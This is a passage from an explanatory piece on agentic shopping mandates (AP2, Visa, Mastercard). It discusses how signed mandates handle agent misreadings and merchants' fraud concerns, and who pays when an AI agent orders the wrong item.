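A mandate also helps merchants by giving them evidence to answer a customer who falsely claims that an agent acted without permission. According to the earlier Mondaq article, merchants are likely to block agents with their existing anti-fraud tools if there is no accepted way to prove authorisation.

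A mandate does not correct a misunderstanding that the agent wrote into it. If the user signs without noticing the error, the signature proves that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was right.

In the earlier hypothetical, 150 orders were wrong, 60 because of slips on the website and 90 because the agent misread the instruction. If the mandate contained every relevant condition and a program compared each order with it perfectly, the program would stop all 60 slips. It would not stop any misreading that the agent had also written into the mandate. If all 90 misreadings were written in and users corrected half of them before signing, 45 wrong orders would remain, each with a valid signature.

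Users might correct fewer than that. In Everett's voting experiment, most participants missed changes on a review screen, and a user who approves purchases on a phone may be no more careful. Signing could leave such a user worse off, because the merchant could use their signature as proof that they accepted the wrong size.

More detailed mandates would catch more errors but would take longer to check. The Mondaq alert recommends that companies specify how much discretion an agent has over conditions the user didn't mention, and ask for the user's approval before unusual or risky purchases. It acknowledges that making users review the terms before every purchase would reduce disputes but also make agents less attractive.

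Another objection is that proving an agent's mistake does not determine who pays for it. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar quotes the commentator Noyes, who considers current protocols "dangerously low on commercial terms" and criticises AP2 by name. Massar agrees there is a gap and sees Target's terms as the retailer's own attempt to fill it. A signed mandate for size 9 might show the agent was at fault, but the shoe shop has still filled a valid order, and the user may have to claim against the agent's company.

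Mastercard asks on its site whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay when an agent orders the wrong underwear, and says the standards that would settle this are still being developed. According to the Mondaq alert, following Visa's rules does not protect an agent company from its customers' claims. Users therefore have reason to check the agent company's terms for any promise to pay for the agent's mistakes.
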